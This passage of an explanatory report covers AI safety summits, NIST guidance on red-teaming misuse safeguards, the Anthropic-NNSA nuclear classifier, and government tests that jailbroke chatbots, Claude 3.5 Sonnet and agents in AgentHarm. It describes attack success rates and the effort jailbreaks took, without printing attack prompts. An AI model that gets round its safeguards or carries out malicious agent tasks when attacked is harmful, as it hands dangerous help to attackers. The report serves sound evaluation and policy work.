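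The same argument took place inside the summit. A roundtable under Marietje Schaake of Stanford University concluded that the societal risks of known models were themselves "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". According to the UK government's summary, the group wanted better use of existing rules, such as those on privacy and liability, and tests that accounted for how people use a model.

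The organisers replied that governments could address both frontier risks and existing harms. The chair's summary records a range of views on priorities, but says work on the two is "not mutually exclusive". According to the UK government, participants wanted governments to tackle existing harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. The declaration calls fairness, bias, privacy and similar issues "critically important".

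This answers the charge that the summit dismissed present harms, but not the complaint about how it divided its attention. Of the two-day meeting's four roundtables on types of risk, one dealt with AI's effects on society, while the others covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The declaration's agenda for future work was also about frontier risks.

Misuse is hard to place in this dispute because it was already happening. The government's discussion paper reported that people were jailbreaking models to get help with cybercrime, and the chair's summary listed AI-enabled crime among current harms. Stronger safeguards could protect against fraudsters now and more dangerous users later. They would do much less about discrimination, since a biased model can harm people even when everyone uses it as its developer intended. On discrimination, therefore, the critics were complaining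 about a real conflict over priorities.

Others were more worried that the declaration was vague. Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, told ITPro that open-source developers were close behind the leading companies and would not follow the declaration's guidelines. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the test would be cooperation on "concrete governance steps". He hoped the next summit, in South Korea, would produce agreement on international standards and monitoring.

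### What the Seoul summit added

Britain and South Korea co-hosted that summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Shortly beforehand, UK AISI published its first test results, which showed that five unnamed models were all highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. On the first day, leaders of the EU and the ten countries that had taken part in the Bletchley session on testing agreed to a general declaration. The text appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

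The ministers' agreement on the second day, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), was more relevant to misuse. Representatives of 27 countries and the EU signed it. China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement, while Mexico was a new participant.

The ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including the risk that a model would help someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described these as the points at which a model's risks would be unacceptable "without safeguards in place". The commitment went well beyond "biotechnology", but the countries had agreed only to work on the thresholds over the following months. They had not yet decided how much help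 with a weapon was too much, or how well a safeguard had to resist attack once a model crossed a threshold.

Companies made more specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit. On its first day, 16 of them, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the frameworks would examine the potential for misuse given a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people used it.

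Each framework would also set the thresholds at which a severe risk became "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They would publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The agreement to hold back dangerous models was a substantial change from the White House commitments of July 2023, which had contained no such promise, although the new commitments were still voluntary.

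The commitments also took safeguards into account, which the US order's definition did not. A company could release a model with dangerous capabilities if safeguards kept the risk low enough. Suppose a developer finds that its model could give expert help with a biological weapon, but releases it because filters block that help. If somebody then discovers a universal jailbreak, the reason for releasing the model may no longer hold.

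The developer's own framework would largely determine whether it then had to withdraw the model. Each company chose its own thresholds, so there was no common list of CBRN capabilities or common level of resistance to jailbreaks. Developers could require anywhere from a few days to months of red-teaming before counting a safeguard as adequate.

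## How did agencies turn the risk language into tests of safeguards?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments could each decide how hard to test their safeguards. Two months later, on 26 July 2024, the US AI Safety Institute published draft advice on how to test them and took comments until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The document, NIST AI 800-1, is voluntary guidance for developers of dual-use foundation models. A second, much longer draft followed in January 2025.

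NIST sets developers seven objectives:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from theft and other unauthorised access, where necessary.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Reduce the risk before release.
6. Watch for misuse after release and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages these risks.

NIST classes jailbreaking as unauthorised use, so jailbreaks fall mainly under objectives 4, 5 and 6, and the security measures under objective 3 do little against them.

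NIST warned in the first draft that methods for evaluating safeguards were new. Six months later it added that the safeguards themselves are "often brittle", and gave refusal training as its example.

NIST's guidance takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the 2023 executive order. Under that definition, a model stays in the category even if it has safeguards. A company considers safeguards later, when it estimates the "residual risk" that remains with them in place and decides whether to release the model.

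### Evidence before reliance

Two of NIST's recommended practices deal directly with jailbreaks. In Practice 4.2, NIST recommends that companies red-team their safeguards. A company should give the red team a defined goal, a measure of success, and at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. It should also try to remove legal obstacles, for instance by waiving terms of service that forbid attacks on the model. NIST suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product.

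Red-teamers cannot responsibly make a weapon, so they often need a harmless stand-in task. NIST advises that the stand-in should be at least as easy as the real task. A team that fails at an easier task would probably fail at the real one too.

In Practice 5.1, NIST advises companies to gather evidence that safeguards work before relying on them to prevent misuse. The evidence can come from red-teaming or from how similar safeguards have performed on models already in use. NIST does not specify how much evidence is enough or how long a safeguard should withstand attacks.

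### One attacker, from threat profile to release

Under objective 1, a company writes "threat profiles". Each describes an attacker, the chain of tasks leading to harm, the tasks where the model could help, and the harm itself. An appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests several kinds of attacker, including a lone actor with limited expertise and resources.

Suppose a company writes a profile in which this person wants to obtain and release a known pathogen that spreads between people. The company lists the barriers the person would face. A model might lower the technical barriers, such as the practical laboratory skill that textbooks do not convey. It can help only indirectly with operational ones, such as access to equipment and materials. The company then considers how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds to what the person could already do, and how likely the model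 is to get them past each barrier. A pathogen that could start an epidemic scores very high on severity, so the company tests further.

Objective 4 starts by measuring the model's capability with cheap automated tests, because a model that fails easy biology questions is unlikely to guide anyone through hard laboratory work. NIST cautions that these tests are often inconclusive for the best models, which already match human experts on many simpler tasks. The company therefore runs an uplift study in which novices work with a harmless virus, and finds that the model without safeguards helps them considerably.

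The company then has to find out whether its safeguards would keep that help from the attacker. NIST recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's. With invented but plausible figures, the comparison might look like this:

| | Attacker in the threat profile | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| People | One | Five |
| Working time | 15 hours a week for 26 weeks (390 hours) | 8 hours a day each for 10 days (400 hours) |
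| Skill at jailbreaking | Self-taught | Professional |
| Knowledge of biology | Little | Two members are virologists |
| Time for new public jailbreaks to appear | Six months | Two weeks |

The test may not be too strict, even though the red team has far more skill than the attacker and almost the same number of hours. The team has only two weeks, while the attacker can wait for other people to publish jailbreaks over half a year. There may also be many such attackers, and only one has to succeed. NIST suggests making up for gaps like these by giving the team more resources or more access to the model, or by dividing a complex task into smaller pieces.

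If the team gets past the safeguards after 50 hours, the company has little reason to rely on them against someone with nearly eight times as long. Under objective 5, the company could strengthen the safeguards and test again, restrict the riskiest biology help to verified researchers, or delay the release. If the team is still failing after 400 hours, the company has some evidence that the safeguards work. NIST would still have the company consider a "margin of safety" for jailbreaks that people discover later, with a larger margin where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. An epidemic calls for a large margin, though NIST does not specify a number.

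### What changed in the second draft

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute responded with long appendices on measurement, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyberattacks. It also put more weight on marginal risk, adapted the advice for developers of open models, and added recommendations for others in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores.

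The new draft was more detailed, but NIST also softened several of its recommendations:

| | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that safeguards work | "Reliable evidence" | "Evidence" |
| Red team | External experts who are meaningfully independent of the developer | People able to do the task, with independence as one factor to consider |
| Limits on risk | The company sets a threshold for each threat profile | The company considers risk in the light of its own tolerance |
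| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |

The softer wording made it easier for a company to say that it had followed the guidance while using its own staff to attack its model. It took no legal protection away from the public, because neither draft was binding.

Some of the softening fits what industry had asked for. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted the institute to acknowledge the limits of current measurement and to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. NIST conceded in a footnote to the second draft that the state of the science might make some objectives hard to achieve fully. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had asked for separate treatment of open and closed models and for attention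 to networks of interacting AI systems. The AI Alliance, another commenter, later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

Other groups had less success. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* proposed rearranging the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from before training to the aftermath of an incident. NIST added a diagram of that life cycle but kept the objectives in their original order. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, pointed out in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that accidents and misaligned systems would need separate guidance. The second draft still excluded accidental harms.

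The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the second draft a marked improvement but asked for further changes. It argued that companies should include independent experts in their red teams, because the experts they employ have an interest in the outcome. It also wanted social scientists involved, since a realistic threat profile depends on how criminals behave as well as on what a model can do. The group was concerned about privacy too, because users often type sensitive information into chatbots and a company looking for jailbreaks could end up reading a great deal of it. It recommended monitoring methods that show the company only anonymised, aggregated data.

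Biosecurity researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made the most useful criticism for testing safeguards. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), they asked how developers would know which safeguards reduce risk. They proposed adding groups to uplift studies so that some participants would use a model with safeguards and others a less protected version.

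If 10% of novices in a study completed a harmless laboratory task with the internet alone, 30% with an unprotected model and 14% with a protected one, the safeguards would have cut the model's uplift from 20 percentage points to 4, a reduction of four-fifths. A compliance rate doesn't measure that reduction. But participants would have to try seriously to jailbreak the protected model, or the study would overstate the safeguards' effect.

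The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also wanted NIST to extend the guidance to specialised biological models, which the center considered the greatest source of risk from newly designed pathogens. It urged NIST to more firmly discourage companies from testing models on the synthesis of dangerous, transmissible agents, because such a test could cause an accident or leave behind a recipe.

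Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the executive order that called for the guidance. NIST does not seem to have published a final version, and a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still described the guide as a draft.

The British institute, UK AISI, published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in early 2025. They are narrower than the American guidance and focus on whether a developer can justify its confidence in its safeguards. The developer first states what the safeguards have to achieve, then describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, and plans how to reassess them after release. Stating the requirement first makes it harder for the developer to run tests and then call whatever resistance it finds sufficient, although the developer still chooses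 the requirement, as in the United States.

### Who was supposed to do the testing

The government was also expected to test models. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 24 October 2024, made US AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers for safety testing. Within 180 days, or by late April 2025, the institute was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their public release, to assess whether they could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts autonomously.

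These tests measured capability. The institute's other duties covered safeguards. Biden told it to issue guidance on developing measures against misuse and testing whether they worked, and the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 cites that instruction. The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings about models, including how well any protective measures had worked. The testing was voluntary. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed in August to let the institute test their models before release.

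US AISI was to lead the unclassified work, while other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could assist offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department and two other bodies had to plan classified evaluations of chemical and biological threats. The Energy Department alone was to handle nuclear risk, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

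To coordinate this work, US AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November. Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* described it as a way to implement the memorandum. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. According to SIIA, US AISI would chair the group. PNNL (2024), one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, announced that it was among ten laboratories to join. MeriTalk reported that the taskforce's remit covered critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

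### Nuclear secrets and the Anthropic classifier

A company can hire virologists to write questions about pathogens and mark a model's answers, but it cannot do the same for nuclear weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Its staff may not know which questions to ask, or whether an answer reveals a dangerous secret or is plausible but wrong. Officials can judge the answers but cannot freely explain their judgement to people without clearance. Biden's memorandum therefore called for facilities where the NNSA could use classified threat information to test companies' models, both largely as supplied and, where appropriate, with modifications that might bring out more of their abilities.

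Anthropic, which develops Claude, began working with the NNSA in April 2024. In August 2025 the two announced that they had built a classifier to distinguish conversations in which users might be seeking help with nuclear weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy (Salem, 2025, *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*).

According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, then drew up a list of signs of nuclear risk at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier.

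Anthropic did not want to give its users' conversations to a national-security agency, so it generated artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic used the feedback to refine the classifier before repeating the process.

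In this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, these figures reveal roughly what share of the prompts were harmful:

(100 − 96.2) ÷ (100 − 94.8) = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73.

About three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would have contained only around 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms on 80 prompts is a good result, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb (3 ÷ 80), the true rate could still be almost 4%. In real traffic, harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones, and even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 100 alarms in 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear matters.

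The classifier produced some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a portion of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

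Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in practice, and the red-teamers' experience partly supports this. But the published figures measure how well it recognises nuclear requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that its artificial prompts were clear examples of harmful or harmless exchanges. A user attempting a jailbreak would try to disguise a harmful request. A test like the one in NIST's Practice 4.2 would have a well-resourced team try to get such requests past the classifier and measure how far the team succeeded.

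Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies. According to the forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum releases material on nuclear risk only after experts have reviewed it, because publications on the subject can spread dangerous information. Outside researchers may therefore have to judge the classifier mostly by the figures Anthropic has chosen to publish.

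## What did the first government tests of 2024 find?

Governments as well as companies have published evidence on safeguards. UK AISI released the first government test results, covering five large language models, on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), the testing focused on how people could use such models to undermine national security.

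In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair recalled that the responsible government department had employed one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. It had run the published tests in April and had also tested one frontier model before release. The chair promised to share more about pre-release testing later.

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* identifies the five models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. They came from major developers, and the public was already using them. Each developer received the detailed findings for its own model. Everyone else learned that some popular chatbots had weak safeguards, but not which ones, and outside researchers could not repeat the tests on the same models.

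### How UK AISI tested the safeguards

The testers drew harmful questions from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse, and from a private set that the institute wrote about particular capabilities that worried it. The private questions asked for information that people with innocent purposes would be unlikely to need.

HarmBench covers much more than weapons. DailyAI listed some of the requests behind the results, including ones for an article denying the Holocaust, sexist emails about female colleagues and a text urging somebody to commit suicide. These are harmful, but none would help anyone with a weapon or an intrusion. A high compliance rate on HarmBench is therefore weaker evidence of a security problem than the same rate on the private set.

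The testers asked each model the questions directly, then again with a jailbreak. UK AISI used one attack for each model. It called these attacks relatively basic, and they required only the access that any software developer can buy. The testers adjusted each attack on a small group of questions, then measured its success on others they had held back.

A language model judged whether each answer complied, and human experts also graded some answers. The institute reported two compliance rates, one based on only the tested model's first answer to each question and the other on the most compliant of five answers to the same question under the same attack.

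UK AISI could not score the accuracy of the harmful answers because neither set of harmful questions came with correct answers that it could report. Instead, it scored answers to a private set of harmless questions on subjects similar to those in its private harmful set. If an attack confused a model, the model's score on the harmless questions should fall.

### Results with and without an attack

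Most models refused most harmful questions when the testers asked them directly. Green complied most often, with a compliance rate of 28% on the private set. When the testers used an attack, every model in the published results complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question in both sets.

The attacks did not substantially lower the models' scores on the harmless questions. UK AISI concluded that a jailbroken model's compliant answers may also be correct. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that models treat harmful and harmless questions alike once the attack has worked. A model could answer a harmless chemistry question well but give a vague or evasive answer to a dangerous one.

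The institute gave most of its compliance rates only in a chart, and journalists read different figures from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported 90% to 100% compliance over five attempts. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* reported 98% to 100% and didn't mention the five attempts, so its readers could easily have assumed that each question needed only one attempt.

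The figures for single attempts were lower and more varied. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that models complied with 8% to 28% of the private questions without an attack, and with 56% to 100% on the first attempt under attack.

### How five attempts raise a compliance rate

Suppose a model complies with probability *p* each time somebody asks a question, and that the attempts are independent, so that a refusal on the first try has no bearing on the second. The chance of at least one compliant answer in *n* attempts is

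1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the model complies with 60% of attempts, it will comply at least once in five attempts about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4^5).

| Chance of compliance on each attempt | Chance of at least one compliant answer in five |
|---|---|
| 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 92% |
| 60% | 99% |
| 80% | 99.97% |

After five attempts, a model that refuses 40% of attacks looks identical to one that refuses 20%. The phrase "almost every question" therefore hides most of the differences between the models, and a developer could cut an attack's success rate from 80% to 60% without changing the headline result.

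The five-attempt figure is still relevant to security because somebody who wants dangerous information will not stop at the first refusal, and asking again takes almost no effort. An attacker can also easily tell a refusal from an answer, though a novice may be unable to tell which of several answers is correct. A developer that monitors its users would have five chances to notice the attacker instead of one, but UK AISI had not yet studied how other layers of safeguards affect an attack.

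The calculation also assumes that the model is equally likely to answer every question. If a model always answers 60 questions out of 100 and always refuses the other 40, its compliance rate is 60% after one attempt and 60% after five. Real models fall somewhere between these two extremes, and the tests of Claude later in 2024 indicate roughly where.

### Four models or five?

UK AISI wrote that "all tested LLMs" were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. It assessed five models, but its published safeguard results cover only Red, Purple, Blue and Green, and it did not explain why the fifth, Yellow, was missing. The institute said it had concentrated on the most capable models for some problems, and Yellow's science answers were less complete than the others', so the testers may have left it out of the safeguard tests.

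Press reports disagreed about the number of models involved. Infosecurity Magazine correctly reported that the institute had assessed five models and tested four of them against jailbreaks. Cybersecurity Dive described the safeguards of all five as ineffective, DailyAI also wrote that all five were highly vulnerable, and Engadget mentioned only four models.

The published evidence supports the claim for four models, each tested with one attack. The phrase "every tested model" suggests a broader survey, though a fifth model would not have changed the finding much, given how easily the four failed.

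### What a jailbreak could release in spring 2024

In the same exercise, UK AISI gave the models more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology and compared their answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most models did about as well as the experts. Purple did better than the experts on questions that called for new experimental ideas in advanced biology, while Green did slightly worse than the experts. In computer security, the best models solved more than half of 83 puzzles written for high-school students but made little progress on 12 puzzles for university students, even though one success in three attempts counted as a pass.

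A successful jailbreak could therefore give a user expert-level scientific knowledge but only elementary help with a cyberattack. Green, the model that most often answered harmful questions without a jailbreak, was also one of the weaker models at science, so compliance rates alone would have been a poor way to rank the models by danger.

The comparison with experts is also limited. Only two people answered each basic biology question, and only three answered the advanced chemistry questions. The tests also focused on retrieving knowledge. UK AISI planned to test longer scientific planning next and was already running uplift studies.

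The institute also planned to examine how likely real users were to find and use particular attacks. An attack that is basic for professional red-teamers may be obvious to only some criminals, and the May results do not show which ones. The institute wrote that its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

These scores describe the models of April 2024. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that UK AISI could still jailbreak every frontier model as of December 2025, but that some had become much harder to break.

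### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 19 November 2024, the British and American institutes published test results for a named model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. According to their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, each institute ran its own tests during a limited period before the release, and Anthropic saw the findings before the model went public. The tests covered biology, cyber capabilities, software development and safeguards.

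In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI identify the jailbreaks only by numbers and letters. Most of the attacks were already public or used a public technique, and the testers applied them to the upgraded model with little or no change. The results are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

UK AISI used three sets of harmful requests. The first consisted of HarmBench questions on illegal activities, cybercrime, and chemical and biological weapons or drugs. UK AISI left out the material on hateful speech, which had made the May figures hard to interpret. The second consisted of 46 questions from a private set on criminal activity that it had developed in consultation with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. These covered suicide and violence, fraud, and illegal purchases or sales, so they bear more on policing than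 on national security. The third, AgentHarm, tested the model as an agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps.

UK AISI had developed its main attack on the previous version of Sonnet, where it succeeded on the first attempt for 98.7% of the HarmBench questions and 97.1% of those on criminal activity. On the upgraded model, those rates fell to 77.8% and 71.8%. The institute cautioned that an attack tuned on one model usually works less well on another, so the fall may have had little to do with stronger safeguards.

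UK AISI's other attacks gave mixed results. A second public attack worked better on the upgraded model than on the old one. A third worked less well on the upgraded model, succeeding at least once in 20 attempts on 19% of requests, compared with 53% for the old one, and the answers it obtained were shorter and less helpful. UK AISI called this last test exploratory. Whether the upgraded model was more robust depended on the attack, so a test with only one attack could have supported either conclusion.

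### Checking the assumption of independence

UK AISI published rates for both one attempt and five, so readers can check the calculation about repeated attempts. The third column below applies the formula to each single-attempt rate, and the fourth gives what the institute measured.

| Attack and questions | One attempt | Five attempts, if independent | Five attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
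| Main attack, HarmBench, upgraded model | 77.8% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| Main attack, criminal activity, upgraded model | 71.8% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| Second attack, HarmBench, upgraded model | 35.7% | 89.0% | 60.7% |
| Second attack, HarmBench, old model | 25.0% | 76.3% | 35.7% |

The formula overestimates the success rate of five attempts in every case. On the criminal-activity questions, the model refused about 15% of requests all five times. If the attempts were independent, that figure would be 0.2%. Some questions were evidently much harder to get answered than others, and repeating them did not help much, so the 99% in the earlier example is best read as an upper limit.

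Making five attempts still raised the second attack's success on the upgraded model from about a third of questions to three-fifths. The question sets were small, though, so a single criminal-activity question shifts the rate by more than two percentage points.

Repeated attempts also multiply mistakes in grading. If an automated grader wrongly counts 5% of refusals as compliance, and its mistakes are independent, it will find at least one "compliant" answer in five for about 23% of the questions that the model always refused:

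1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23.

UK AISI knew about this problem. Its staff read at least one of the answers to each question that the grader had marked as answered in any of the five attempts. For each combination of model, question set and attack, they also checked at least 80 random answers that the grader had marked as compliant. They agreed with the grader more than 95% of the time in most cases, and more than 90% of the time for the main attack on the upgraded model.

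### Accurate answers and successful agents

UK AISI tested whether the main attack made the upgraded model less capable, using GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The model answered 60.6% correctly without the attack and 60.1% with it. Like the May results, these scores are evidence only about harmless questions. The institute acknowledged that its question-and-answer tests did not directly measure the quality of harmful answers, and listed this among the improvements it wanted to make.

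The AgentHarm tests measured how much of a malicious task the agent completed, as well as whether it agreed to try. A simple attack raised the upgraded model's compliance rate from 12.9% to 84.4% and its harm score, which measures success at the task, from 5.8% to 70.6%.

These are large increases, but the tasks were easier than real crimes. The agent worked with artificial tools that were cut off from the outside world to prevent harm. Even then, UK AISI staff who read the results found that the agent often failed to look up web pages, or explained away a tool's errors instead of trying another approach.

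### How US AISI scored helpfulness

The American institute used the same three HarmBench categories as UK AISI, but scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of marking it as compliant or not. A refusal scored 1, an accurate outline with some gaps scored 3, and a comprehensive, accurate answer scored 4. A score of 5 required mastery of the subject.

Without an attack, 98% of the upgraded model's answers scored 1. US AISI then tried four attacks, including UK AISI's main attack. Under each one, at least half of the answers scored 4 or more, and at least 14% scored 5. The attacks worked across all three categories, including chemical and biological weapons or drugs.

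This scale is more informative than a compliance rate, but another language model assigned the scores without a set of correct answers to check against. To do the scoring, US AISI used a non-public version of the upgraded Sonnet that did not refuse requests, because an ordinary model might have declined to read the most harmful material.

US AISI's first grader was a lightly modified version of StrongREJECT, a published grader, and it often gave perfect scores to answers that staff considered not very helpful. US AISI revised it until it agreed better with staff scores for 50 sample answers. The final version matched the staff exactly on 32 of them and came within one point on 47. The staff had scored the samples by intuition, without a written standard, so this comparison is fairly rough.

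The grader UK AISI used in May drew on the same research as StrongREJECT. It may also have scored answers too high, although human experts graded some of the same answers.

### What the two institutes concluded

US AISI found that publicly available jailbreaks got Anthropic's model to answer most harmful requests in every category it tested. UK AISI judged that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions. Both institutes noted that their findings matched earlier research on other companies' models, so the results did not suggest that Anthropic was unusually careless.

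Both institutes also called their findings preliminary and warned against reading them as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release. They had tested only the safeguards built into the model, and a company may have other ways of preventing misuse. They had little time, and real users would probably find better attacks. What counts as a harmful request is partly subjective, and companies and countries draw the line differently.

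US AISI suggested that future tests account for the time and information needed to construct a jailbreak, to show which attackers could manage it. The 2024 figures cannot show this. An attack that works on 78% of questions might have taken ten minutes or several weeks to develop, and the difference matters to a government worried about terrorists.

### What the upgraded Claude could add

The institutes also compared the upgraded model's capabilities with those of the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They chose models that were already available so they could judge what the new one might change in practice, which is close to assessing its marginal risk.

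The tests found only small differences in cyber capability between the upgraded Sonnet and the other models. US AISI and UK AISI reported that the upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of 40 public security challenges, while the best of the other models solved 35%. On UK AISI's own tests, it solved 36% of the tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", compared with 29% for the best of the others. An attacker would have gained little by jailbreaking the new model instead of an existing one.

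In biology, the model mostly scored well below human experts on LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The May questions, whose results seem to contradict this, relied more on knowledge, and US AISI chose LAB-Bench because models were already close to expert level on many knowledge tests. When US AISI gave the model software tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings, so the public summary of what a jailbreak might release was incomplete in the area where the two governments had most reason for concern.

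### OpenAI's o1

On 18 December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published their second joint test, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI had released o1 on 5 December. The evaluation covers cyber capabilities, biology and software development, but contains no tests of safeguards.

The institutes gave no reason for the omission. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) noted in the technical report that they had tested a version without all the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release. This may explain the omission, since jailbreaking that version would have revealed little about the product that customers received. A model with fewer protections can be suitable for measuring capability, because refusals interfere with the tests.

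Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the cyber part of this test, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Overall, o1 performed about as well as the models already available, except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the others could. It solved 45% of the 40 public security challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models.

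o1 solved an average of 35% of the challenges with a single attempt and 45% with ten. If the attempts had been independent and the challenges equally hard, ten attempts would have raised the rate to almost 99%. As with Claude's refusals, the results depended heavily on the task, and o1 failed some challenges on every attempt.

OpenAI tested o1's resistance to jailbreaks and published the results in its *o1 System Card* (2024), which did not include the institutes' evaluations. Neither institute's published findings on o1 included a figure for jailbreak resistance to compare with OpenAI's.

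## How much harder did models become to jailbreak in 2025?

The best-defended models became much harder to jailbreak for help with biological misuse, but progress on other kinds of request was much slower. Most of the evidence comes from the safeguards chapter of the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In that report, published in December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. This is a stronger claim than the one it made in May 2024, when it could not score the accuracy of the harmful answers. The later jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

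### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, without naming either. On the earlier one, an expert red-teamer needed just 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability. The later one took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Both attacks achieved a high rate of compliance with requests about biological misuse, so the comparison is between the effort needed to reach roughly the same result:

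(7 × 60) ÷ 10 = 420 ÷ 10 = 42.

The institute rounds this to "~40x". The exact figure matters little because the ratio depends heavily on the shorter time. If the first test had taken 15 minutes, the ratio would have been 28.

UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the expert time needed to discover jailbreaks was rising "for certain models and categories of harmful requests". Two models are too few to establish how fast it was rising. The comparison gives no reason to expect another 42-fold increase over the next six months, which would have brought the time to almost 300 hours. The two models may also have come from different companies, in which case part of the gap could reflect one developer taking more care than the other, a difference that could already have existed in 2024.

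Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose the two systems were equally strong, and that a tester had the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work on either. The probability that the second search would take at least *r* times as long as the first is then

1 ÷ (1 + r).

For a ratio of 42, this probability is 1 ÷ 43, or about 2.3%. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation if UK AISI chose the pair before seeing the times. But the institute had studied more than 30 systems by then, and a large gap is easier to find when there are many pairs to choose from.

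The difference between the attacks is better evidence of real improvement than the ratio. A publicly documented weakness was enough to break the earlier system, but an expert had to invent a new attack to break the later one.

### Why testers began to count hours

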